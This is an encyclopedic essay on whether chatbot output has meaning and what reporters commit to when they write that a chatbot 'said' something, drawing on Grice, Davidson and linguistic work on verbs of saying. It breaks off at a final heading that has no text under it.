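# Quoting a Computer: Whether Machine Output Has Meaning and Whether the Machine Says It

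## Outputs, speakers and kinds of meaning

Philosophers of language and mind ask whether the text and speech that computers produce have meaning as human sentences do, whether the machine itself means anything by them, and what people commit themselves to when they report a computer's output as they would a speaker's words. Older discussions used question-answering programs and chess computers as examples. Chatbots, which answer questions on almost any subject in fluent prose, have made the topic more important in practice, because people now pass machine output on to one another every day, often with the verb "said". Here, "output" means any string of characters or sounds that a computer produces, whether or not the string has meaning.

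A simple exchange will serve as the example. A user types "What is the capital of Spain?" and Claude, a chatbot made by the company Anthropic, returns "Madrid is the capital of Spain". Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, open with this case, which they take over from the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever. Nothing about it is strange. The string looks like a grammatical English sentence, and a reader who takes it as one will learn something true. Yet it raises three separate questions:

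- Does the text mean that Madrid is the capital of Spain?
- Does Claude mean that Madrid is the capital of Spain?
- What does a person claim who writes "Claude said that Madrid is the capital of Spain"?

Stone and Stojnić discuss the text and set aside what Claude means, which they call the harder and perhaps more interesting matter. Reports of the output raise a separate question, because someone who writes "Claude said that ..." may be claiming only that certain words appeared on a screen, or that output with a certain content appeared, or that Claude put that content forward as true, as a witness would. The reporter does not normally vouch for the content, so "Claude said that Barcelona is the capital of Spain" could be an accurate report of a false answer.

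Human slips of the tongue show that a speaker's words can differ from what the speaker means. The linguist Victoria Fromkin collected more than six hundred speech errors over three years, and Fromkin (1971), in *The Non-Anomalous Nature of Anomalous Utterances*, quotes a definition of a slip as an involuntary departure from the sounds, grammar or words that the speaker intends. One of her speakers, talking about getting up in the morning, said "I really like to" and then corrected "like" to "hate". Fromkin's explanation is that people store words partly by meaning, and that the speaker, searching among verbs of wanting and not wanting, retrieved the opposite of the intended verb and said it before noticing.

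In a public example from May 2022, the former US president George W. Bush was criticising Russia's attack on Ukraine when he condemned "a wholly unjustified and brutal invasion of Iraq". He then shook his head and said he meant Ukraine. His words referred to Iraq even though he was talking about Ukraine. Cathey (2022), in *Bush condemns 'unjustified and brutal' invasion of Iraq, instead of Ukraine*, wrote that he "mistakenly referred to" an invasion of Iraq, which reports his words without presenting them as his opinion. Slips can also turn a truth into a falsehood. In an example from Stone and Stojnić, a speaker who has cats in mind says "Rats belong to the family felidae". That answer would lose points in a trivia contest, however obvious the mix-up.

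So the slips show only that the question about the words and the question about the speaker can have different answers. Bush meant something other than what his words meant, but with Claude it is an open question whether anyone or anything meant anything at all. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that if no one and nothing did, the words have no meaning either.

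### Natural meaning, speaker meaning and sentence meaning

Most of the vocabulary for this dispute goes back to the British philosopher Paul Grice, whose paper *Meaning* (1957) separated two uses of the verb "mean". In "smoke means fire" or "those spots mean measles", one state of affairs indicates another, which Grice called natural meaning. In "three rings on the bell mean that the bus is full", the rings have non-natural meaning, the kind that words have.

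He offered several tests for telling them apart. Nobody can consistently say "those spots meant measles, but he hadn't got measles", because if the spots naturally mean measles, the patient has measles. But one can say that the three rings mean the bus is full and add that it isn't, because the conductor has made a mistake. One can also say that the conductor meant something by the rings, while nobody meant anything by the spots. And one can put what the rings mean in quotation marks, as "the bus is full", but not what the spots mean.

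Machine output has plenty of natural meaning. When an answer appears on the user's screen, it means that the server is running, just as smoke means fire. But a chatbot can also return "Barcelona is the capital of Spain", and if this string means that Barcelona is the capital, it does so even though Barcelona is not. By Grice's test, then, any meaning the Madrid output has about Spain must be non-natural.

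Non-natural meaning divides further into sentence meaning and speaker meaning. Sentence meaning is what words conventionally express in a language, once context has settled what words such as "that" and "it" refer to. "Madrid is the capital of Spain" expresses that Madrid is the capital of Spain. Speaker meaning is what someone means by an utterance on an occasion. The two often differ without the speaker making a mistake. A diner who asks "Can you pass the salt?" means it as a request, though the sentence is a question about ability. They can also differ because of the speaker's ignorance. In Green's *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, a neighbour says "That deerhound is beautiful" to draw attention to a dog that is in fact a wolfhound. The neighbour refers to the wolfhound, but the word "deerhound" still stands for a different breed.

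Grice argued that to mean something, a speaker must intend to produce a belief in an audience by getting the audience to recognise that intention. A man who leaves someone else's handkerchief at the scene of a murder, so that the detective will suspect its owner, intends to produce a belief. But he does not mean anything by the handkerchief, since his plan works only if the detective fails to recognise his intention. The recognition must also help produce the belief. If I show Mr X a photograph of his wife being over-familiar with Mr Y, he will draw his conclusion from the photograph whatever he thinks I intend. If I draw a picture of the same scene, his conclusion depends largely on whether he thinks I am informing him or just doodling. Grice therefore counted the drawing, but not the photograph, as a case of meaning something.

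The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* sets out the resulting definition in three conditions. Someone who produces an utterance *u* means by it that *p* exactly when there is an audience towards whom the speaker has three intentions:

(a) that *u* will lead the audience to believe that *p*;
(b) that the audience will recognise intention (a);
(c) that this recognition will be the audience's reason for the belief.

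When Anne says "I know where the keys are", she wants her listener to believe it because the listener sees that she wants to communicate it. Later writers call this kind of intention a communicative intention, while Grice preferred "m-intention". For requests and orders, the intended effect is an action instead of a belief.

Philosophers have found cases that fit the definition badly. A student who tells the examiner that the Battle of Waterloo took place in 1815 does not intend to give the examiner a new belief. A railway employee who reads out departures over a loudspeaker may not care whether any passenger believes them. Both still seem to communicate something. Grice also held that speaker meaning is more basic than sentence meaning, and that a sentence means what its users standardly mean by it. This claim about where sentence meaning comes from needs more defence than the distinction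 between the two.

Grice touched on one machine, the traffic light. He was inclined to say that its change to red meant that the traffic was to stop, but he thought it very unnatural to say that somebody, such as the local authority, meant this by that particular change. He concluded only that there seemed to be "some sort of reference to somebody's intentions". A traffic light has a small, fixed set of signals, and someone decided in advance what each is for.

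### Intentionality, original and derived

Philosophers use "intentionality" for the property of being about something, which is a broader notion than meaning. In *Intentionality*, Dennett and Haugeland (1987) contrast a belief about icebergs with an iceberg, which is not about anything. The term is easily confused with intending to do something, but as Speaks (2007) points out in *Intentionality*, an intention is just one of many mental states that are about things, alongside beliefs and judgements. A communicative intention has intentionality, but so does a fear of spiders, which need not involve any wish to communicate.

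Things outside the mind are about things too. The blue stripe on Speaks's map of South Bend, Indiana, is about the St. Joseph River, and the needle of the fuel gauge in his car is about the petrol in the tank. Many philosophers think the aboutness in these cases depends on minds. Original intentionality is aboutness that does not depend on anything else being about something. On the usual view, a person's belief that the weather in South Bend is dreary has it. Derived intentionality is aboutness that a thing has only because people made it or use it to represent something, as with the map. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* applies this idea to words and drawings, holding that they have content insofar as a speaker uses them to convey the contents of her mind.

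Dennett and Haugeland use a vending machine to show how much derived meaning depends on users. The machine, built in the United States, goes into a certain physical state whenever someone inserts a quarter, and its owners treat that state as "quarter received". If a worthless disc triggers the state, the machine has made an error. The owners then ship the machine to Panama, whose quarter-balboa coin matched the American quarter in weight, size and metal. Both coins trigger the same state as before, but the quarter-balboa is now the right coin and the American quarter is the counterfeit. Nothing inside the machine has changed, but accepting an American quarter is now an error because people want the machine for something else.

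Dennett and Haugeland also describe a case closer to a chatbot. An encyclopedia has derived intentionality. Suppose someone puts its contents into a computer and builds a question-answering system on top of the index. A naive user might feel in contact with another mind, but on the standard view the system is still a tool, and its answers are about things only through the people who use it. The American philosopher John Searle, who used his Chinese room argument to deny that running a program is enough for understanding, likewise wrote that in artifacts "we extend our own intentionality". Dennett and Haugeland do not endorse this reasoning. They call it persuasive but not really an argument, and they find it most promising to deny that human mental states have a special, original kind of intentionality at all. Philosophers can therefore agree on the definitions while disagreeing about how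 they apply, even to people.

### How three kinds of machine produce text

If output gets its meaning from people, it matters at what point in the process a person decides what the output will be. That point varies a great deal between machines.

When someone enters 7 + 5 on a pocket calculator of a common design, it stores each digit as a pattern of four on-off values, 0111 for 7 and 0101 for 5. An adding circuit combines them into 1100. That is twelve, too large for a single digit, so another circuit adds 0110 and gets 1 0010, the codes for 1 and 2. A third circuit lights the segments of the display that form "12". Engineers chose the code, the rules of addition and the shapes of the numerals, and the user chose the sum. The output "12" follows from those choices, although nobody chose it and the engineers need never have thought about that particular sum.

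In the simplest template systems, such as those that produce a bank's form letters, an employee writes a text with gaps and the program fills them from a database. Stone and Stojnić note that the designers of such a letter have never met the customers the word "you" refers to, yet each customer understands it. A system that writes weather forecasts needs more steps. It starts with numbers from a weather simulation, such as a south-westerly wind of 12 knots at noon and 25 knots at nine in the evening. One set of rules determines which changes are large enough to mention. Another selects the words, so that a rise in speed becomes "increasing" and nine o'clock becomes "late evening". A third puts the words in grammatical order, producing "South-westerly 12, increasing to 25 by late evening." Nobody has to read this forecast before it goes out. But a designer decided what every phrase is for,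 including the hour at which "late evening" begins, and built the system so that its sentences would match its data. On the conventional account that Stone and Stojnić describe, such text gets its meaning from this design.

A large language model, the kind of system behind Claude, is a neural network, which is a very large set of adjustable numbers that turns an input into an output by arithmetic. Software first splits text into fragments, often shorter than a word, and gives each fragment a number. (Engineers call these fragments tokens. Philosophers use "token" differently, for a single occurrence of a word.) Given the fragments so far, the network assigns a probability to every fragment that could come next. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

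P(x₁, x₂, ..., xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × ... × P(xₙ | x₁, ..., xₙ₋₁)

In the first stage of training, the developers run the network over a huge amount of human writing. At each position in the text, an automatic procedure adjusts the network's numbers to make the fragment that came next a little more probable. No one enters a dictionary or a grammar. In an example from Stone and Stojnić, the network comes to handle the word "racket" differently when "tennis" and "serve" are nearby than when "din" and "banging" are, because that improves its predictions.

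A network trained only in this way continues text but does not reliably answer questions. So the developers have people rate answers, and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the ratings. They then adjust the language model so that it tends to produce text the reward model scores highly. Each score is for a whole answer and may reflect its truth, politeness, flattery or length.

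When a user asks about Spain, the system computes probabilities for the next fragment, picks one at random roughly in proportion to them, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Small differences can change the outcome. *Nash Equilibrium Text* (2026), a paper on methods for choosing among fragments, gives an example in which a model is asked for Spain's political capital. Choosing the most likely fragment at every step produced "The answer is Barcelona". But with the rest of that answer held fixed, the model gave "Madrid" a probability of about 0.40 where the city's name appears, and "Barcelona" about 0.30.

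People make choices all along this route. Authors wrote the sentences in the training data, and many of them wrote that Madrid is the capital of Spain. Developers chose which data to use, raters preferred some answers to others, and the user picked the question. The company that runs a chatbot also usually adds written instructions that the user does not see, and the software may insert passages from a web search. But Stone and Stojnić stress that the engineers who design chatbots do not design the form and content of the output, whereas the makers of the weather system do. A company can choose the content, much as the writer of a form letter does, by instructing its chatbot to answer a certain question with a certain sentence. A chatbot can also output "Madrid is the capital of Spain", though, without anyone having chosen that content for it.

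## The verb "say" and its inanimate subjects

It may seem wrong to report that Claude "said" its sentence about Madrid if nobody chose the content, but such reports are common. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that phrases such as "AI said" and "we asked AI" became markedly more frequent after the release of OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) lists "say" among the things that can lead people to see machines as human. On this view, "says" in "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" gives ChatGPT the role of an agent, which can encourage readers to think of an intentional speaker.

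But people also write that a sign says "Slow down!" or that a letter says the rent is due, and nobody thinks the sign or the letter has intentions. Linguists have studied such sentences, and their work helps show whether English "say" requires a speaker.

### Agents, holders and an empty "it"

Major and Stockwell, in *"Say"-ing without a Voice*, compare four sentences:

- Mom says "Slow down!"
- The sign says "Slow down!"
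- The sign says "Slow down!" on it.
- It says "Slow down!" on the sign.

All four share a core of the verb and some "linguistic material", a term from the linguist Jane Grimshaw. It means a direct quotation or anything that a direct quotation could replace. A sign can say "Quiet please!", say to shut up, or say something rude. The material is required, since "The sign says" is not a complete sentence. It also cannot be a picture. A sign can have a picture of a deer on it or say to watch out for deer, but it cannot say a picture of a deer.

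The sentences differ in the role of the subject. Mom is an agent, someone who does something, like Mittie in "Mittie fed a dog". In "The sign says 'Slow down!' on it", the sign is what linguists call a holder, something in a certain state, like Mittie in "Mittie owned a dog". In the last sentence, "it" is an expletive, an empty word used only because an English sentence needs a subject, as in "it is raining".

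Major and Stockwell support this division with several tests. The adverb "deliberately" goes with agents, so "Mary deliberately said 'Do not go out!'" is fine, but "The shirt deliberately said 'Watford' on it" is not. "With enthusiasm" describes how an event went, so it also suits Mary but not the shirt. The same is true of "was saying", which needs an event in progress, just as "Mittie was feeding a dog" is natural and "Mittie was owning a dog" is odd. A phrase such as "for ten days" measures how long a state lasts, so a sign can say "Do not go out" for ten days, but it is odd to report that Mary said "Do not go out!" for over an hour, since saying it takes her a second. The phrase "to us" adds a recipient, which only an agent can have. Mom can say "Slow down" to us, but "It said 'Slow down!' to us on the sign" is ungrammatical.

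The sentences with "on it" and with the empty "it" fail every test except the one for states. They report where some words are. The "it" is empty, since English speakers use it even when there are two signs, writing "It says 'Slow down!' on the signs" and not "They say". They also can't add "itself" to this "it", although "The sign itself said 'Slow down'" is fine.

The evidence on the plain sentence "The sign says 'Slow down!'" is less clear-cut, and it matters more for machines. Major and Stockwell find that a radio passes every test for agents and events that they try. It can deliberately say "Do not go out!", say it with enthusiasm, and be saying it when someone walks in. A radio can also be the holder of a state, as when it says "SNY" for five minutes until someone cleans the dirt off the "O" in the maker's name. A newspaper or a sign also passes the "deliberately" test, but is slightly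 odd with "with enthusiasm" and "was saying". Major and Stockwell assume that a subject's built-in capacities affect which verbs suit it, so that a kettle can whistle and a rock cannot. This may explain the difference, since a radio produces speech over time and a sign only displays it.

They attribute the difference to Voice, an abstract element of grammar that connects the subject to the rest of the sentence, rather than to the verb. One kind of Voice supplies an agent and another supplies a holder. If there is no Voice, English inserts "it" as the subject. "Say" itself requires only linguistic material.

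These are judgements about single sentences, and linguists disagree on some of them. Grimshaw (2014), in *General and Specific Aspects of Verb Meanings*, treats "say" as the bare form of a skeletal meaning that all verbs of saying share. "Assert", "ask" and "comment" add information about the kind of exchange, while "mutter" and "write" add the means. In its fullest use, "say" has an agent, a recipient and linguistic material, as in "The teacher said to the students that the exam was easy". Grimshaw treats a sign, however, as only the location of the words. Major, Sikuku and Diercks (2022), in *"Say"-complementation*, report that Grimshaw found "The sign said to the tourists that the park was closed" doubtful, while Major and Stockwell find it reasonably natural. Both sides accept that "say" does not need an agent, but they disagree on whether a sign can be one in the grammatical sense.

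The subject of "say" need not be an agent, even when it is a person. In an example from Major and colleagues, someone who met Kayla the day before reports, "She says that she is coming to the conference tonight." The speaker could add "cheerfully" or "to me" to "said", but not to this "says". Major and colleagues conclude that the present-tense report describes a state, connecting content with its source without describing the act of speaking. Lubukusu, a Bantu language of Kenya, has a verb, *-li*, that only connects content with its source and takes no recipient or adverb of manner. Its subject can be a man called Wekesa or a letter, and in either case the sentence means that he or it "says that the children left".

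### Books, transcripts and gloves

Anand, Grimshaw and Valentine Hacquard studied which subjects communicative verbs can take. Their classification, described in Anand and Korotkova's *Speech reports*, covers 322 senses of verbs such as "say", "argue" and "claim". All 322 can have a person as subject, and 202 can have a book. None can have a notepad or a glove, at least in a communicative sense. Books, reviews and notepads are all "repositories of information", but only some repositories put their information forward. A critic's review can claim that the food is good, but the critic's notepad cannot, even if it contains the same words.

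Anand and Korotkova explain the difference by public commitment. On their account, reading a book is a form of conversation in which the book makes commitments, whereas a transcript or a set of data makes none. Such commitment does not require a state of mind, so the review can claim that the food is good even though it cannot believe that it is.

There is linguistic evidence against reading "the book claims" as short for "the author claims", which would put a mind in the sentence. A book can claim to be the only Polish guide to Riga if "guide" means a guidebook, but not if it means a person living there. A letter can threaten to bore the reader to death but not to visit next week, even if its author plans to. The commitments may depend on an author having written the book, but the grammar attaches them to the book.

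"Say" also has a looser use. We can write that a transcript or a bloody glove "says" that Bill is the murderer, but not that it "claims" this. Yan (2022), in *The structure of SAY verbs and temporal modification*, gives the example "Suspect #2's sweating says that he is guilty". Here "says" is close to "shows", and the meaning is like Grice's natural meaning, except that the suspect may be sweating and still be innocent. Unlike the other uses, this one does not allow direct quotation. A book can say, "This is a great restaurant", but a glove has no words to quote.

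### Calculators and chatbots

The judgements that follow on calculators, robots and ChatGPT are the author's own, and other speakers of English may not share them all.

"The calculator says 12" behaves like "The sign says 'Slow down!'". The calculator can say 12 for ten minutes, until it switches itself off, and one can also write "It says 12 on the calculator". "The calculator deliberately said 12" sounds like a joke, and "The calculator said 12 to us" is odd. As with signs, "say" does not work for pictures, so a graphing calculator can show a curve but cannot say one. If the calculator has a loudspeaker and reads its results aloud, it becomes natural to report that it said "twelve" very loudly, or that it was saying "twelve" when the battery ran out. The calculator has turned from a holder into something much more like an agent. But the circuits that add 7 and 5 are the same as before,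 so if the silent calculator has no mind, adding a loudspeaker does not give it one.

"ChatGPT said that the shop was open" is closer to a sentence about what the radio said. A reporter can add "with enthusiasm", or write that ChatGPT was saying it when the connection dropped. "For ten days, ChatGPT said that the shop was open" describes a series of answers, whereas with a sign it would describe one lasting display. The present-tense "ChatGPT says that the shop is open" resembles the report about Kayla in passing on content together with its source. With the empty "it", "It says on ChatGPT that the shop is open" treats ChatGPT as a place where words appear. English therefore lets a reporter present the same answer as an act, as content from a source or as text in a location.

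"Deliberately said" needs more care than "said" because the adverb adds a claim about intention. When a sign deliberately says "Do not go out!", readers naturally assume that whoever put it up chose the words. With "ChatGPT deliberately said that the shop was open", usually nobody chose the sentence, so a reader will either think of the company, which may have given instructions about the shop, or credit the system with a purpose.

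The grammar of "say" separates machines from people in at least one place. Major and Stockwell imagine that Mary has a "Kayla" tattoo. One can write "It says 'Kayla' on Mary's arm", but "Mary says 'Kayla'" can only describe something Mary utters, not the tattoo. By contrast, a robot with "Made in Japan" printed on its back does say "Made in Japan", even when it is switched off. The robot can also say the words aloud, so like the radio, it can be either the speaker of the words or the surface they appear on.

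### Verbs that require more than "say"

Of the reporting verbs in Major and Stockwell's sample, only "say" moves easily between agents, holders and the empty "it", although they note that "read" may do so too, as in "It read 'Hamburgers' on the sign". With "tell", they accept "The sign tells tourists not to feed the animals" but not the same sentence with "on it" added to show where the words are. They also reject "It tells tourists not to feed the animals on the sign".

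The table ranks some common verbs by how much they add to "say". The ranking and the example with "complain" are the author's. The ranking is rough because the verbs add different kinds of thing.

| Verb | What it adds | Example without a human subject |
|---|---|---|
| say | nothing beyond the words or content and, usually, a source or place | The sign says that the park is closed. |
| tell, ask | a message for someone, or a question | The survey asks whether people work more than 40 hours a week. |
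| claim | a public commitment to the content | The review claims that the food is good. |
| admit | a commitment to something already in play, usually with reluctance | The book admits that Mary is the murderer. |
| complain | displeasure | The letter complains about the noise. |

"ChatGPT told me that the shop was open" adds a recipient to "ChatGPT said that the shop was open." Someone who reads the answer over a friend's shoulder can report that ChatGPT said the shop was open, but not that ChatGPT told them so. The addition is modest, since signs can also tell tourists things.

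"ChatGPT admitted that it had made a mistake" adds much more. According to Anand and Korotkova, "admit" fits when the people in the reported conversation already nearly accept the content, and the admission settles it. So listeners usually take what someone "admitted" to be true, though they need not. In one of their examples, the Greek scholar Eratosthenes thinks that the Earth is round, his peers "demonstrate" to him that he cannot be right, and he finally admits that it is flat.

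Suppose ChatGPT correctly answers "Madrid", the user insists that this is wrong, and ChatGPT then outputs "You're right, I made a mistake". A report that ChatGPT said it had made a mistake would be accurate. "Admitted" would suggest that there was a mistake and that ChatGPT had resisted acknowledging it. Unsurprisingly, newsrooms dispute the use of "admitted" and "apologized" for chatbots.

"Complain" adds a feeling to the meaning of "say". Linguists disagree on how far such verbs can apply to things other than people. Major and Stockwell reject a sentence in which a sign "bitches" at tourists, while Anand and Korotkova accept one in which a book "bitched". We can say that a letter complains because its writer was annoyed. When someone reports that ChatGPT "complained that the question was unfair", there is normally no annoyed writer, so the reporter seems to be either attributing the displeasure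 to the machine or joking.

Some verbs restrict their subjects for reasons that have little to do with minds. A book cannot whisper, and Yan judges that a message cannot exclaim. But a voice assistant that lowers its volume can whisper, because "whisper" requires a quiet voice.

### Grammatical agents and minds

Whether a radio or a chatbot is an agent depends partly on the definition. The entry *say 37.7* in the verb dictionary VerbNet restricts the agent of such verbs to animate beings and organisations, and defines an agent as acting "intentionally or consciously". By that definition, either the radio that was saying "Do not go out!" is not an agent, or it has intentions. Major and Stockwell avoid this choice by identifying agents through how sentences behave. The linguist Ježek notes that scholars disagree about whether agents must be animate and intentional. In *Variable agentivity*,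 Hovav and Levin (2024) note that many English verbs that typically have an agent also have uses without one. Schumacher (2018) argues that machines and natural forces can fill typical agent positions without people conceiving of them differently.

None of this refutes the worry that "ChatGPT says" encourages some readers to imagine a speaker, which would have to be tested by experiment. But researchers who try to measure humanising language do not treat grammar alone as enough to make a phrase humanising. Under the coding instructions in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), "the AI thinks" counts as anthropomorphic, but coders should not flag a phrase merely because an AI system is its grammatical subject.

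Making a machine the grammatical agent of a sentence does not prove that it has a mind, and the word "said" alone does not show whether the reporter thinks the machine means anything. Even a philosopher who thinks "Siri says" is literally false can keep using the phrase.

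## Direct quotation and indirect report

A reporter's claim also depends on whether "said" introduces a direct quotation, which reproduces the original words, or an indirect report, which gives their content in the reporter's own words. Either works when a person has spoken plainly. But a computer's output may have no content to report, in which case a direct quotation could be true while an indirect report would be false.

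In 2012 a reader of the website AskPhilosophers imagined a program that strings words together at random and happens to print "I am a janitor" first. The reader asked whether this output was language and, if so, what it meant. Greenberg (2012), one of the site's philosophers, was inclined to answer that the marks are not even words. One argument for this view is that whoever or whatever produces words must intend someone to understand them. A reporter can still put the output in quotation marks, which suggests that a source has to meet very few conditions to be quoted.

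### Displaying a shape

In *Quotation*, Davidson (1979) describes quotation as a way of referring to written or spoken shapes by displaying samples of them. In "'Janitor' has seven letters", the first word is a sample of the shape the sentence is about. This is pure quotation, which doesn't report anyone's speech.

The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued against an older view, which he found in the logician Alfred Tarski, that a quotation is just a name. On that view, the letters between the quotation marks are an accident of spelling, like the "A" that "Atlanta" and "Alabama" share. This leaves unexplained how people can quote an expression they have never seen before. Davidson also rejected the idea that a quotation spells out its contents from a fixed stock of letters, because teachers use quotation marks to introduce Chinese or Khmer script to people who do not yet know it.

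Direct quotation displays words as a sample, which needs a shape but no meaning, so in quotation, as Davidson puts it, "nonsense makes sense". If a random program prints "Janitor the am", we can quote its output directly, but we can't report that it said that janitor the am, because an indirect report has to convey what the words mean.

Direct quotation goes beyond pure quotation by reporting an event. Bary and Maier (2021), in *The landscape of speech reporting*, give direct and indirect reports almost the same analysis. Applied to the program, it looks like this, where ∃e means "there was an event e" and ∧ means "and":

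- Direct: ∃e [say(e) ∧ agent(e) = the program ∧ form(e) = "I am a janitor"]
- Indirect: ∃e [say(e) ∧ agent(e) = the program ∧ content(e) = that the program is a janitor]

The direct report gives the form of what the program said, and the indirect report gives its content. The agent can be merely grammatical, like the talking radio, and need not have a mind. Bary and Maier add that a report of form alone cannot serve as evidence for a claim, because it does not introduce one. They make this point about Plains Cree, an Algonquian language of Canada, which has a verb for introducing someone's exact words.

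Oishi (2025), in *Speech act theory of quotation*, holds that direct quotation revives an act that the original speaker performed with the words, such as asserting or promising, while pure quotation and scare quotes concern the words themselves. On this account, if a program performed no such act, a reporter who quotes it is only displaying a string, even if the sentence has the grammar of a direct quotation.

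### Saying the same thing

Indirect reports have puzzled logicians because familiar inferences fail in them. In an example from the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Davidson, Donald (1917–2003)* (1998), Galileo said that the earth moves, and the earth is the third planet from the sun, but it does not follow that Galileo said that the third planet from the sun moves.

Davidson's solution, in *On Saying That* (1968), was to divide the report into two sentences: "Galileo said that. The earth moves." The word "that" points to the reporter's next utterance. The report is true if Galileo and the reporter are "samesayers", meaning that some utterance of Galileo's meant the same as the reporter's utterance of "The earth moves". They need not share a language, so an English report can be correct even if Galileo knew no English.

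On Davidson's account, an indirect report is true only if the original utterance has a content that the reporter's words can match. If the random program's string means nothing, then "The program said that it was a janitor" is false.

A reporter may also need more than one sentence from the source to find a match. Davidson imagines someone who says "There's a hippopotamus in the refrigerator" and then explains that it is roundish, has a wrinkled skin and costs a dime, and that he squeezes two or three for breakfast. At some point it becomes wrong to report that he said there was a hippopotamus in the refrigerator, because by "hippopotamus" he seems to mean "orange". More output from the random program would not help a reporter in this way, but more from a chatbot usually would, since a user can ask what it means by "janitor" and get a relevant answer. Such answers make the output easier to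 interpret, although they do not prove that the chatbot has beliefs for the interpretation to fit.

Several philosophers have criticised the idea of samesaying. Biro (2021), in *What Galileo Said*, objects that an accurate report must account for tense, which English does by adjusting the verb after "said", as in "ChatGPT said that the shop was open". Davidson's second sentence stands alone, so its verb cannot be adjusted to follow "said", and Biro argues that the two utterances therefore don't say the same thing. Cresswell (2000), in *How Do We Know What Galileo Said?*, concludes that samesaying belongs to pragmatics, the study of how people use language, rather than semantics, the study of what expressions mean.

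Herman Cappelen and Ernest Lepore object more broadly to tying indirect reports to semantic content in *On an Alleged Connection between Indirect Speech and the Theory of Meaning* (1997). Ordinary reports are often loose. Someone who has read a long answer about opening hours may report that ChatGPT said to go before noon, even if no sentence in the answer means that. If such reports do not closely follow semantic content, people's readiness to accept "Claude said that Madrid is the capital of Spain" is poor evidence that Claude's string has that content.

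This looseness has limits. In Brasoveanu and Farkas's *Say Reports, Assertion Events and Meaning Dimensions*, a teaching assistant called John says that everybody in the class understood a certain notion. A colleague who knows that Susan is in the class can report that John believes Susan understood it, but a report that John said Susan understood it can be challenged. A reporter also cannot treat a hint as something the speaker said. If Mary says "Peter ate some of the cake", she may be hinting that there is some left, but she has not said it.

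Brasoveanu and Farkas hold that an indirect report with "say" is true or false relative to a particular assertion. A denial such as "Jessica didn't say that Sam had an appointment" likewise concerns a particular conversation, even if Jessica was having another one at the same time. Chatbots normally hold many conversations at once, so "ChatGPT didn't say that the shop was closed" can be true of one user's conversation while ChatGPT is telling someone else that the shop is closed. If these reports require an assertion, a meaningful string is not enough, and it is disputed whether a chatbot can assert anything. Direct quotation with "say" does not require an assertion, since it can also introduce questions and commands.

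### The janitor sentence in each form

The table applies each form of report to the random program.

| Form | Example | What it needs from the output |
|---|---|---|
| Pure quotation | "I am a janitor" has eleven letters. | a shape |
| Direct quotation | The program said, "I am a janitor." | a shape and an event of producing it (for Oishi, also a speech act) |
| Indirect report | The program said that it was a janitor. | content |
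| Mixed quotation | The program said that it was "a janitor". | content and the quoted shape |
| Scare quotes | The "janitor" has printed another line. | nothing, since the reporter chooses the word |
| "According to" | According to the program, it is a janitor. | content from a source of information |

The first two examples are acceptable, though "printed" would be more cautious than "said". The indirect report, the mixed quotation and the report with "according to" sound like jokes, because they treat a random string as information about the program.

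Mixed quotation puts part of an indirect report in quotation marks. Davidson noticed it in one of his own sentences, roughly 'Quine says that quotation "has a certain anomalous feature"'. He was mentioning the quoted words to mark them as the philosopher W. V. Quine's, but he was also using them, since otherwise his sentence would have had no verb after "quotation". A mixed quotation can therefore misreport the source's words or attribute content to a source that expressed none.

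With scare quotes, a writer uses a word in its usual meaning while marking it as odd, often to withhold endorsement. Davidson once resolved to use single quotation marks for mentioning words and double ones for scare quotes, but after struggling for a couple of years he realised that many quotations do both. Readers face the same difficulty when a writer says that a chatbot "apologised". The quotation marks may mean that the word was someone else's, or that the writer doubts that a chatbot can apologise.

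In Bary and Maier's framework, "I" refers to the agent of the context, who is normally the speaker. A reporter who quotes directly can keep "I" without deciding who the agent was. An indirect report requires the reporter to replace "I", usually with "it", "he" or "she", and therefore to identify the agent.

If "I" in the random program's output refers to the program, the sentence is false, because the program does not clean buildings. If it refers to the programmer, the sentence might be true by luck, but the programmer did not choose it and was not speaking through it. If the context has no agent, "I" refers to nothing, and the string makes no complete claim even if "janitor" has its ordinary meaning. This last answer seems best for random output.

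When a chatbot prints "I am a janitor", the letters are the same, so pure and direct quotation work as before. But now there is a conversation that can help to settle what "I" refers to:

- If a user has asked for help with a job application, "I" stands for the user, and it would be wrong to report that ChatGPT said that it was a janitor.
- In a short story, "I" stands for the narrator.
- If the user has asked ChatGPT what it does for a living, "I" seems to stand for ChatGPT. The indirect report is then natural, and what it reports is false.

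Even in the last case, philosophers disagree about what "ChatGPT" is. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, treats a chatbot as a fictional character distinct from its software, and notes that Siri remained the same character when its software changed. On this view, "I" would refer to a character. Stone and Stojnić take sentences with "I" literally. In one of their examples, ChatGPT's output contained a promise to judge a writer's essays "by reading them", but ChatGPT had not retrieved them. They count this as a false statement about ChatGPT, which it could not be if "I" referred to nothing.

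### "According to ChatGPT"

The phrase "according to ChatGPT" may seem to avoid the problems with "said". Bary and Maier tentatively place "according to" in a small class of its own, because it names a source without describing an act of speaking. One can say that Sumo said loudly, or over the phone, that a film was terrible, but not "According to Sumo loudly, the film is terrible". So a reporter who writes "According to ChatGPT, the shop is open" does not present ChatGPT as doing anything.

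A test with "if" shows that the source is still part of the main claim. "If the shop is open according to ChatGPT, then it is open" is a substantial claim about ChatGPT's reliability. "If the shop is reportedly open, then it is open" is almost trivial, because "reportedly" only adds a comment on where the information came from.

Word order also affects how far the reporter backs the claim. "ChatGPT said that the shop was open" normally leaves the reporter free to add that it was closed. In "The shop is open, ChatGPT said", the main claim is that the shop is open, and on Bary and Maier's analysis the reporter gives it hedged support. That support can be very weak if the reporter is known to distrust the source. A writer who wants to pass on a chatbot's answer without backing it can therefore put "ChatGPT said that" first.

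"According to" still requires content. In Bary and Maier's analysis, "According to *x*, *p*" is true if *p* holds in every possible situation compatible with what the speaker heard from *x*. A string without content is compatible with every situation, so it cannot support a report about a janitor. A user learns about Madrid from ChatGPT only by reading its output as English, whereas the height of the liquid in a thermometer corresponds to a temperature by a fixed rule. This difference counts against treating "according to ChatGPT" like "according to the thermometer", as someone who doubts that chatbots produce meaningful language might do.

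### What makes a mark a word

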